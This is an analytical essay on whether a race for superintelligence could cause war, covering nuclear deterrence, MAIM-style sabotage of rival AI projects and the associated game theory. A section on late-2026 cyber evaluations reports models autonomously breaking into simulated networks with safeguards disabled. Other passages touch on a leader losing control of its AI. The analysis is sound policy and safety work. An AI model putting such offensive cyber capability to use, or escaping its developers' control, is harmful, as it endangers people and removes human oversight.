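In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies Fearon's two explanations to a race for superintelligence and considers the commitment problem the more serious. When a government breaks a treaty, other countries can normally punish it by cutting trade or military cooperation, but they could not punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Any promise the leading state made before superintelligence would then depend entirely on its goodwill.

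Delaney thinks a state that develops superintelligence alone would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining such an advantage. One reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent, because reliably neutralising a rival's nuclear forces would be so hard. The 26 percent threshold in the running example lies between these estimates, so a state that was certain its rival would have superintelligence next year would attack if it agreed with Delaney and bargain if it agreed with the reader. If war would cost more than 4, the state would bargain in either case. Delaney writes little about how the cost of a nuclear war would affect the decision.

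Another reader expected superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product at first, with military uses that grew slowly and attracted little notice. Rivals would then lose power in a way closer to the eight small steps than to a single collapse, and might never have a good reason to attack. They might also not realise how much weaker they had become.

Delaney suggests making AI capabilities more transparent but warns that this could backfire by giving a rival more reason to worry. Powell's account of the 1930s illustrates the danger, because better information brought war closer. Britain made concessions partly because it was unsure what Hitler wanted, but as it learned more, it became convinced that it could not satisfy him.

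Delaney proposes investigating better lie detectors as a way to check that leaders mean what they promise, but these would address only part of the problem. They could expose a leader who was already planning to break an agreement, but could not bind one who meant to keep it and would have a strong reason to change course two years later, or a successor who had promised nothing. Delaney's other idea, a superintelligence that would refuse to help its country overpower others, comes closer to what Fearon's argument requires, because it would limit what the leader could do after the shift.

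### What the state behind can demand before the shift

A state that expects to become weaker has leverage while it can still threaten to fight. In the running example, with an even chance of winning and a war cost of 2, the leader must give up a share of this year's stake equal to 0.3 + 2.7q to keep the peace, where q is the chance of a ruinous shift next year.

| Chance of a ruinous shift next year | Share of this year's stake needed to keep the peace |
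|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 14% | 68% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 26% | 100% |

At 14 percent, the ministers could therefore demand more than twice as much as they could if no shift were coming. After a ruinous shift, they could demand nothing. A promise of yearly payments would be worth little once they were weak, so they should ask for things that would keep their value, such as computing power on their own territory or limits the leader could not quickly reverse.

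The leader may prefer to delay a deal. In a study of agreements to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states make deals only when damaging conflict would occur without one, and that deals are most likely early in a programme or when it seems close to success. Late deals are more generous to the state with the programme, so a government that expects one has reason to refuse an early offer and keep building. An AI leader that followed this strategy would depend on its rival recognising the late stage when it came. No single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes dangerous, so the rival might attack too soon or miss its chance to bargain.

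The state behind also has less leverage when war would be more damaging. If war would do it 4.5 in damage instead of 2, fighting would be worth only 0.5 to it, and the leader could prevent war by giving up half of one year's stake, even if the state's collapse was certain. If the damage would be 5 or more, the threat of all-out war is worth nothing. The destructiveness that makes preventive war between nuclear powers unlikely therefore also makes it hard for the weaker one to gain much by threatening it. The weaker state would have to find threats that would hurt it less to carry out, or persuade the leader that a crisis could get out of control.

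Most smaller states cannot credibly threaten war. At a war cost of 2, a state with a 20 percent chance of winning gains nothing by fighting, so the leader has no military reason to make concessions to it. Dutch leverage comes from lithography machines rather than a threat of war, but it is also temporary. It lasts only until the leader has all the machines it needs or its AI helps it build its own.

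## What an AI lead does to nuclear and conventional deterrence

A nuclear power can threaten to make war ruinous only if enough of its weapons would survive an attack and reach the attacker's cities. Strategists call this a secure second strike. If a lead in AI let one state destroy or block its rival's entire force, the rival would have to bargain as if it had no nuclear weapons. Fearon, in his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that this is very unlikely, even if one state gets AGI or superintelligence first.

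### What a second strike protects

Fearon starts from a point made by the economist Thomas Schelling. Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could inflict the worst harm on the enemy's people. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy its opponent's cities even if it is losing the war. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Its government has not given them up despite the enormous American advantage in soldiers, tanks and warheads.

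Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win. Better AI would make the leading state stronger in a conventional war without making it care more about, say, Taiwan.

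This protection would end only with a first strike that destroys the rival's nuclear forces before it can use them, or a near-perfect defence against whatever it launches.

### The difficulty of a disarming strike

To disarm a rival, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Suppose the attacker has the same independent chance p of destroying each of N weapons. The chance that none survives is

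p^N.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | No survivors out of 50 | No survivors out of 300 | No survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Under 0.001% | Effectively zero |
| 99% | 61% | 5% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 74% | 37% |

Even an extraordinarily effective attack, with a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, would leave at least one of 300 weapons intact 95 percent of the time. Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. North Korea probably has around 50 warheads, so an AI lead would threaten its deterrent long before it threatened Russia's.

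These figures make a strike look safer than it would be, because real failures are often connected. Fearon stresses that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse against the real target. Suppose planners are 90 percent sure that their plan would destroy 99.9 percent of 300 nuclear weapons, but see a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw would leave about 150 intact. AI might improve their simulations, but they could not check whether the simulations were right.

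Random choice also limits what AI can predict. If a general chooses between routes by tossing a coin in private, no AI can know the result until the order goes out. A submarine captain could choose a patrol area the same way, but this would not hide the submarine from an attacker that could detect it, since the attacker would not need to guess where it was going.

An attacker might instead hack the rival's nuclear command system. Fearon proposes separating that system from other networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The separation would have to be strict, because the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges that were not connected to the internet. Even a successful attack would probably disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon admits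 he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he considers this fanciful.

He thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and cheap decoys would multiply the objects a defender had to track. A state that feared a missile shield could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into the leading state's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or releasing them from underwater drones near ports. Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

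### Geist on the limits of computing

Fearon draws on the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), in which Edward Geist of RAND argues that more sensors and faster computers will not make hidden forces visible. Lin (2025) explains Geist's two reasons in a review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

Data can be wrong because enemies plant false information and sensors fail, so an analyst needs a theory about which reports to ignore. The analyst cannot get that theory from the data, because any data used to build it might also be wrong.

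Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a computer must do to solve a problem. More reports rule out some false pictures of a battlefield, but they also give the computer more to reconcile. Suppose an analyst has 50 reports, each of which could describe a real launcher or a decoy. That makes 2^50 possible combinations, about a million billion. Each further report doubles the number, so if no shortcut exists, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more reports in the same time.

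Lin points out that Geist's result applies to the worst possible battlefield. Ordinary battlefields may be much easier to make sense of. Shortcuts often exist, and an approximate answer can take far less computing than the best one. Geist's argument is much stronger for nuclear forces than for conventional ones, because a commander can defeat a tank force after finding most of the tanks, but a few launchers missed in a disarming strike could destroy the attacker's cities.

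Forecasts that militaries will be able to find every target have a poor record. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by the end of 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. No state is known to have this ability. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but a later US survey could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

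AI can also help the side that is hiding its forces. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, calls Geist's "fog-of-war machines", AI systems used to deceive an enemy's sensors, one of the book's most inventive ideas. Lin adds that the hider knows its own forces best and can test its tricks in private. But a state that is behind in AI can test its decoys only against its own weaker models, and decoys that fool those models may not fool the leader's.

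### The case that a large lead could be decisive

Some writers think superintelligence could overcome all of this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, think a superintelligent AI could create openings for a disarming strike. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) contrasts their view with Geist's caution. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described in a 2024 essay how this might work. Better sensors would locate even the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage weapons on the ground, and much better missile defences would stop the rest.

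This combination is more threatening than any of its parts. If a strike destroyed 99 percent of 300 weapons, there would be a 5 percent chance that no weapon got through. A defence that stopped 80 percent of the survivors would raise that chance to 55 percent. Neither the strike nor the defence has to be perfect, although a 45 percent chance of losing at least one city would still deter almost any government.

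The case that an AI lead could undermine nuclear deterrence is stronger if the lead grows quickly. Lin expects a state whose submarines became easier to find to respond with decoys and jamming, as bomber crews responded to radar. But the state might not have time to do this if its rival's AI improved enough in six months to expose a force that took 20 years to build. The case is also stronger because no one can foresee everything AI might do. Fearon repeatedly writes that he cannot see how AI could solve a problem, which is weaker than showing that it couldn't.

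Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state leading in AI would have a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power only if it could reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level that was no longer disastrous. They doubt that this will be possible, and cite forthcoming work by Coates that reaches a similar conclusion.

The sceptics have the better argument when the rival's arsenal is large and varied. The leader would have to defeat submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at once, using methods it had never tried together. It would also have to build and deploy the sensors, drones and interceptors, which would take time and give the rival some warning. The outcome is much less certain for an arsenal of 50 weapons with few hiding places.

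### Why partial erosion is dangerous

An AI lead could make war more likely even if the other side could still retaliate. Suppose a state expects 60 of its 300 nuclear weapons to survive an attack, and its rival's better sensors would reduce this to 15. Fifteen nuclear weapons could still kill millions of people, so a calm rival would have no reason to attack. But the state would want to build enough weapons for 60 to survive again, and the rival might see this as preparation for an attack.

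The danger would be greater in a crisis. A government that could fire 300 weapons if it struck first, but only 15 if it waited, would have a strong reason to strike first. Its rival, fearing this, would have a reason to strike first too. Fearon considers this mutual fear a more likely route to war than a planned disarming attack. He also accepts that the measures states take to restore their deterrents could be costly and dangerous.

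A state's response to a rival's AI lead depends partly on its confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, as well as on how many of its weapons would survive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in this second-strike ability are less likely than states that doubt it to adopt AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

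Mueller warns that mistaken beliefs about a disarming strike can be as dangerous as a real ability to launch one. Nobody can test such a strike, so neither side can prove whether it would work. Governments have to rely on analysts, who may disagree, and on public claims from companies that attract investors by promising astonishing technology. Mueller recommends that the leading state avoid overselling the military potential of AGI, but notes that the US government has much less influence over these claims than the companies do.

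Foreign governments may also see a company's AI capabilities as its country's. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's capabilities as part of American state power. An American company's announcement about superintelligence could therefore frighten the Chinese government even if the US military had no access to the system.

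### How a state behind can restore its deterrent

A nuclear-armed state that doubts its second strike has several ways to strengthen it. They take very different amounts of time.

| Change | Rough time needed | How it helps | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads | Years | More are likely to survive | The rival builds more in reply |
| Mobile forces | Years, or decades for quiet submarines | The attacker has to search for them | Crashes, sinkings and lost contact |
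| Launch on warning | Years to build sensors, then days to adopt | The missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm starts a war |
| Delegated authority | Hours | Killing the leaders does not prevent retaliation | An officer fires by mistake or without good reason |

The quickest changes a government can make to its deterrent are also the most dangerous. A government that expected a rival to overcome its defences in ten years could build submarines. If it expected this in ten months, it might have little choice but to put its missiles on alert and give more officers the authority to launch them.

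China had already begun to expand its nuclear forces. The Pentagon estimated that China had just over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024. It also reported that China had built about 300 new missile silos and was moving towards launch on warning. American missile defences and precision weapons are enough to explain much of this growth, so it is poor evidence that Beijing fears superintelligence. Even so, the larger force leaves China better prepared if American AI improves suddenly.

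Keeping weapons on the move has caused serious accidents. During the Cold War the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One collided with a tanker aircraft over Spain in 1966 and dropped four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium. After another bomber crashed in Greenland in 1968, the United States ended the flights. In 1986 a Soviet submarine sank in the Atlantic with its nuclear missiles on board, after an explosion in a missile tube.

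Launch on warning leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether an attack is real. In 1979 American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training scenario into the live warning system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm without being certain that it was one. If a serious false alarm occurs every five years and leaders have a 1 percent chance of acting on each one, the chance of an accidental war is 0.2 percent a year, or almost 10 percent over 50 years. If hackers with better AI tripled the number of false alarms, the 50-year chance would rise to 26 percent.

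Delegated authority can protect a state against an attack on its leaders, but the people who then make the decision may know very little about what is happening. In October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Out of contact with Moscow and unsure whether war had started, its captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo before other officers calmed him. The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", to ensure its missiles would be fired even if an attack killed its leaders. According to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would make the final decision.

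Fearon mentions stranger options, such as hiding missile submarines in large lakes like Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China, where enemy ships couldn't reach them. A state could also place weapons on the seabed or hide them inside its rival's territory before any crisis. Hidden weapons would be very hard to destroy in a first strike, but a rival that found one in one of its cities would probably assume that an attack had begun.

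### The Soviet Union under the American monopoly

The Soviet Union had no nuclear deterrent between 1945 and 1949. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a crash programme to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American plutonium bomb, supplied detailed information about it, and the programme's managers chose to copy that design because they knew it worked. Soviet scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own but did not test it until 1951. Uranium was scarce, so Soviet teams searched defeated Germany for it and found about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide, which reportedly saved a year.

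Until the programme succeeded, the Soviet army in central Europe served as a substitute deterrent. The Soviet Union could not strike American cities, but it could threaten to overrun Western Europe. In May 1949 an American military committee estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of industrial capacity, but would not stop the Soviet army from advancing. The Soviet Union also spent heavily on radar and jet fighters to shoot down American bombers.

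Stalin took care to appear unimpressed by the American atomic monopoly. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, was stubborn in negotiations with the Americans, who had hoped the bomb would make him easier to deal with. The historian David Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look weak. Both tendencies appeared in the Berlin blockade that began in 1948. Soviet forces cut the land routes to the western half of the city but did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied it.

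The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in August 1949 but lacked a secure second-strike capability for about a decade, because its forces had no reliable way to attack American cities until well into the 1950s. Some Americans proposed attacking before the Soviet arsenal grew, but their government did not attack.

The Soviet case suggests that even a monopoly on a powerful weapon may give a state little control over a determined rival. China and Russia would start from a much stronger position than Stalin did, since both already have nuclear weapons. But slow bomb production limited the American advantage in 1945, whereas a state with a superior AI system could copy it as fast as it found chips to run it on.

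### Conventional war

Fearon's argument does not apply to a state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally. Iraq had a large army in 1991, but the United States and its partners had precision weapons and far better sensors and communications. After weeks of bombing, they forced the Iraqis out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting. Lin traces this success to investments the United States began in the 1970s. AI that made a military much better at finding and hitting targets could give it a similar advantage over a country like Iraq.

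Between nuclear powers, a conventional advantage matters most in disputes over territory that neither would risk its cities for. Fearon points out that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The first state to use AI well in battle could take similar territory, or stop a rival from taking it. If China were ahead, better targeting could help it disable American bases in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. American forces there are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and Fearon would protect them as states protect nuclear forces, by dispersing and hiding them.

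Fearon guesses that the technology will favour the defender once both sides have it. Attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. Drones have already made doing so harder in Ukraine. The danger is greatest while only one side has the new systems, and the other side needs time to buy or build its own.

A large AI lead might also encourage nuclear proliferation. A government whose conventional forces became obsolete within a few years would notice how well nuclear weapons had protected North Korea despite its small economy. The pressure to build them would be strongest on states that had no nuclear-armed ally or no longer trusted the one they had. Trying to build a bomb could provoke an attack, so a stronger security guarantee from an ally would be safer for many of these states.

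### Cyber power at the end of 2026

An AI lead already makes a measurable difference in cyberattack. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports its tests in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a much better protected network with no deliberately planted way in, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

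The institute had spent five months building the Zero Energy simulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took almost three times as long and cost $429. The models also built and repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in these simulations.

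Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the model's safeguards were off. The lack of defenders and the head start make the result a poor guide to an attack on a well-guarded military network. The disabled safeguards matter less when comparing states, because a government that controlled the model could turn them off.

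These results show how much a lead of a few months can matter. In earlier tests, AISI found that leading open-weight models, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A state seven months behind on December 1 would have been at roughly the level of late April, when the best models could defeat a weakly defended network but had not yet beaten a hardened one. The gap could be larger, since AISI cautions that the earlier lag does not show whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

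A state that is behind can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software, but Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Small states are especially exposed because many have few security specialists and depend on foreign software. They can keep essential systems off the internet, and their allies can share warnings and repairs.

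Uncertainty about hacking might sometimes discourage war. Fearon notes that a commander who suspects an intruder in the network cannot be sure that a complicated operation will work. If both sides worry about this, each has more reason not to start a war. But if only the state ahead in AI can find intruders in its own systems while disabling its rival's communications, it could gain a large conventional advantage, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic.

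Such an attack could also affect nuclear forces. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that a state trying to disrupt a rival's military networks might blind that rival and trigger a "dead hand" launch. An attacker that wanted only to win a conventional war would have to leave the rival's nuclear warning and command systems working, which is hard when the same satellites and radars serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

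## Threatening to sabotage the leader's AI project

A nuclear power that is falling behind gains little by threatening all-out war, because carrying out the threat would ruin it too. Sabotaging the leader's AI project would do the state itself much less harm. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy based on threatening such sabotage. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War term "mutual assured destruction".

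Delaney treats the proposal's prediction and its advice separately. The prediction is that states will stop one another from building superintelligence alone. The advice is that governments should make this standoff more stable, because it is the safest feasible way to develop the technology. The prediction could be right even if the advice is bad.

### The proposal

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, restates the argument that capable states would threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it could give that rival sole access to superhuman AI scientists. A state with such access could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Other states could not trust a promise of peaceful use, and they would also be in danger if the leader lost control of its AI. They could act in time because training a frontier model takes huge,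 hot data centres that are hard to bury, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A state would carry out the threat in steps, starting with spying and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that escalating gradually gives the leader chances to back down and lets the state behind find out whether milder measures are enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for the earlier steps, including Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear work and American cyber operations against the Iranian and North Korean programmes, but none of those targets was a nuclear equal of the state that attacked it.

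Hendrycks and Khoja also want measures to keep the standoff from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other how they would respond to particular actions, and keep discussing where the limits lie. They would avoid fortifying their data centres in ways a rival might see as a drastic escalation. Later they would add inspections and technical checks on where chips are. Delaney suggests building data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

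### Prevention instead of retaliation

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threatened state would do | Retaliate after an attack | Disable a project before it is finished |
| What sets it off | A nuclear strike | A judgement that a project has become dangerous |
| What it does to the target | Destroys its cities | Delays or ruins its AI project |
| What has to stay vulnerable | Cities | Data centres, laboratories and supply chains |

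Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that threatening sabotage works differently from threatening nuclear retaliation, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building a bomb. They argue that critics are applying the wrong test when they ask whether retaliation is certain or whether the victim could identify the attacker, because a state has less reason to start a project that is likely to fail, whoever makes it fail. Their argument also requires MAIM to last only for some years, until states can verify an agreement.

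This answers the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of nuclear deterrence, but it leaves governments less time to check whether an alarm is real. A government that is sure it could retaliate can wait to find out, while one that relies on prevention has to act before the project is finished, and so is under pressure to act on the alarm.

### How likely sabotage has to be to work

Strategists distinguish denial, which deters by making an action unlikely to succeed, from punishment, which deters by threatening harm in response. Sabotage is mainly denial. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published days after the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) asked why a leader would stop its project voluntarily, since it loses the project whether it stops or a rival destroys it.

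A simple calculation shows when it would. Let V be the value to the leader of finishing, K what it still has to spend, and q the chance that sabotage stops the project. If sabotage works, the state behind can add a punishment P, such as sanctions. If it fails, the leader is strong enough to escape punishment. Let H be the value of holding back. The threat deters the leader if

q > (V − K − H) / (V + P).

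In these illustrative cases, K is 5.

| Value of finishing | Punishment | Value of holding back | Sabotage must work with a chance above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 63% |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 45% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 90% |

The RAND objection describes the case in the top row, where holding back is worth nothing and only near-certain sabotage deters the leader. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion and warns that a government that could only delay the project through sabotage would have to rely on punishment, which is less stable and more likely to escalate.

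A larger prize makes a leader harder to deter, but V also depends on the chance that the project ends in disaster. Treating V as unlimited, on the grounds that superintelligence would bring unlimited wealth and power, ignores that risk. It would mean that only sabotage certain to succeed could stop a leader from trying, and the same reasoning would justify any gamble. Suppose instead that finishing is worth 100 if the leader keeps control of its AI and −100 if it does not, and that the chance of losing control is 40 percent. Finishing is then worth 20 on average, or 15 after the remaining cost of 5, so a leader that could get more than 15 by holding back would do so without any threat.

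A reward for restraint also deters more than a punishment of equal size, because the leader is certain to receive the reward but suffers the punishment only if the sabotage works. The most valuable reward would be a promise by the trailing state not to race either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) counts such a reciprocal slowdown as an advantage of deterrence over racing. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects. But the trailing state would gain most by stopping the leader and secretly continuing its own work, so it would have to show that it was keeping its promise.

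Hendrycks and Khoja also reply to the RAND critics that threatening sabotage would be useful even if it failed to deter the leader. A leader determined to continue would still have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less provocative methods. If it fortified everything and refused to talk, its rivals would at least have a clearer idea of its intentions. By then, however, the states would be much closer to war.

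### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks's example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. He expects a recursion to take months and to be visible to rivals. MIRI objects that this is the last point at which a state could react, because the same systems that write a company's software could start improving AI and might soon produce a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal.

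Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, creates other problems. A model trained to be better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too, so a ban on improving AI research ability would also cover much ordinary development. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training it. A foreign government would have to judge both its current abilities and its potential from outside the project.

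Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive the attack would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO's borders. Russia does not know exactly what would get one shot down, but the possibility restrains it. If talks fail to make a limit clear, a small act of sabotage can show the leader that it has gone too far.

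Vague limits work well for events that everyone can recognise afterwards, such as a power cut across half a country. Automating research involves no such event. At Anthropic, progress had roughly doubled in speed by October 2026 while people were still doing part of the research. A rival that objected to full automation had no grounds to act, but one that objected to a dramatic acceleration arguably did. A limit this vague lets the leader and its rival sincerely disagree about whether the leader has crossed it.

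MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are far easier to see than what happens inside a laboratory, though limiting them would delay many of AI's benefits. However, the leader has already built the factories and data centres, so an early red line would now require it to give up existing capacity. Schelling distinguished deterring an opponent from compelling it to undo something, which is usually harder because the opponent has to back down in public.

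Any of these lines also requires the trailing state to observe the project, which is hard to do from outside. The original proposal suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat that is supposed to secure them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to start with spying and add inspections later. That avoids the circularity if the early spying is good enough to make the threat believable. If it isn't, the trailing state would have to threaten targets it can see, including some that have little to do with dangerous AI, and the leader would treat that as blackmail.

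### How long the damage would last

Developers monitor training runs closely and save copies along the way, so they can usually resume from an earlier copy after an interruption. Malware designed to damage equipment would encounter many kinds of hardware with different owners, and engineers could switch machines off before it spread. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Scale also limits physical attacks. According to Mazarr's account of the RAND critique, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

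Delaney is less pessimistic. Computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and moving a project underground or spreading it among many sites would take the leader time and money. A state could also make the leader doubt its own models by tampering with them or claiming that it had. A general who suspected a hidden flaw in a military AI would hesitate to rely on it.

A delay is worth less the faster the leader is moving. Suppose a leader that is seven months ahead has to stop for six months while the state behind continues. The gap shrinks to one month. If the leader then resumes at double its rival's pace, it is seven months ahead again after another six months, and at triple the pace after only three. More generally, a state whose rival works m times as fast has to keep the rival's project stopped for

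1 − 1/m

of the time to prevent the gap from growing. That is half the time if the leader is twice as fast, and two thirds if it is three times as fast. One successful operation would not achieve this, and each operation would teach the leader how to prevent the next.

Sabotage is most useful to a state that has a plan for the months it gains, such as strengthening its nuclear forces or negotiating a limit. A state without such a plan would have to keep attacking to prolong the delay.

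Better AI may also make data centres harder to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if leading projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, rivals will be left with only the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja see efforts to harden a project as a warning sign and want states to avoid them. But a company also needs good security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing its models. A government that left its laboratories open to Chinese sabotage would also expose them to many other attackers, and few legislatures would accept that for the sake of stability.

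### Accepting the leader's reply

The threat also fails if the leader thinks its rival would be too frightened to carry it out. According to Delaney, China has reason to hesitate because AI infrastructure is closely tied to the American economy and armed forces, so Washington might see an attack on it as larger than China intended. Washington could also promise in advance to retaliate severely. In addition, China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, which could lead American officials to dismiss a serious one. Gradual escalation would help with both problems, because China could show resolve at each step without starting a war.

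Covert sabotage seems to avoid retaliation, and Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. But secrecy makes the warning less clear. Engineers who find a corrupted training run may blame a fault or a criminal gang, and then their government will not learn which limit it has crossed. If the state responsible admits the sabotage, the limit becomes clear, but the leader also knows whom to retaliate against.

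Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect international norms to change as officials understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd in 1930. Such a change is plausible for cyberattacks, which states already carry out against one another, but much less so for missile strikes on a company's data centre. Mazarr writes that neither Washington nor Beijing currently seems to think in these terms, and he recommends that both promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

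Russia has weaker AI companies than China and less hope of catching up, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason to turn to sabotage. A small state with capable hackers might manage one covert operation but could not survive a serious escalation. Small states may also become targets, because a government that wanted to hurt an American company without striking American territory could attack one of the company's data centres in a third country. The people there would bear the risk without having any say in the project.

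### Root's game of mutual sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to model the race between the United States and China. In the simplest version, the two countries play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better individually by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

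The order of the payoffs produces this outcome. These illustrative numbers are for one of the two countries, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 8 | 1 |
| It sabotages | 10 | 5 |

If its rival cooperates, a country gets 2 more by sabotaging than by cooperating, and if its rival sabotages, it gets 4 more. Sabotage is the better choice in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy. Both countries sabotage, and each ends up with 5 instead of the 8 it would have had if both had cooperated.

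Root finds that "wonder weapons" make the conflict worse. In Root's example, a decisive weapon might raise the payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 10 to 30, which would raise the gain from betrayal from 2 to 22. The victim's payoff would fall from 1 to −20. In the model, the possibility of preemptive strikes also makes cooperation harder.

More surprisingly, playing the game repeatedly also helps less with the wonder weapon. Repetition often helps people cooperate because they can punish a betrayal later. With the payoffs in the table, the threat never to cooperate again is enough to keep the peace if each country values next year's payoff at 40 percent or more of this year's. With the wonder weapon, that threshold rises to 88 percent. Repetition may help less in an AI race because an early gain carries over into later rounds, and because one side may win so completely that there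 is no next round.

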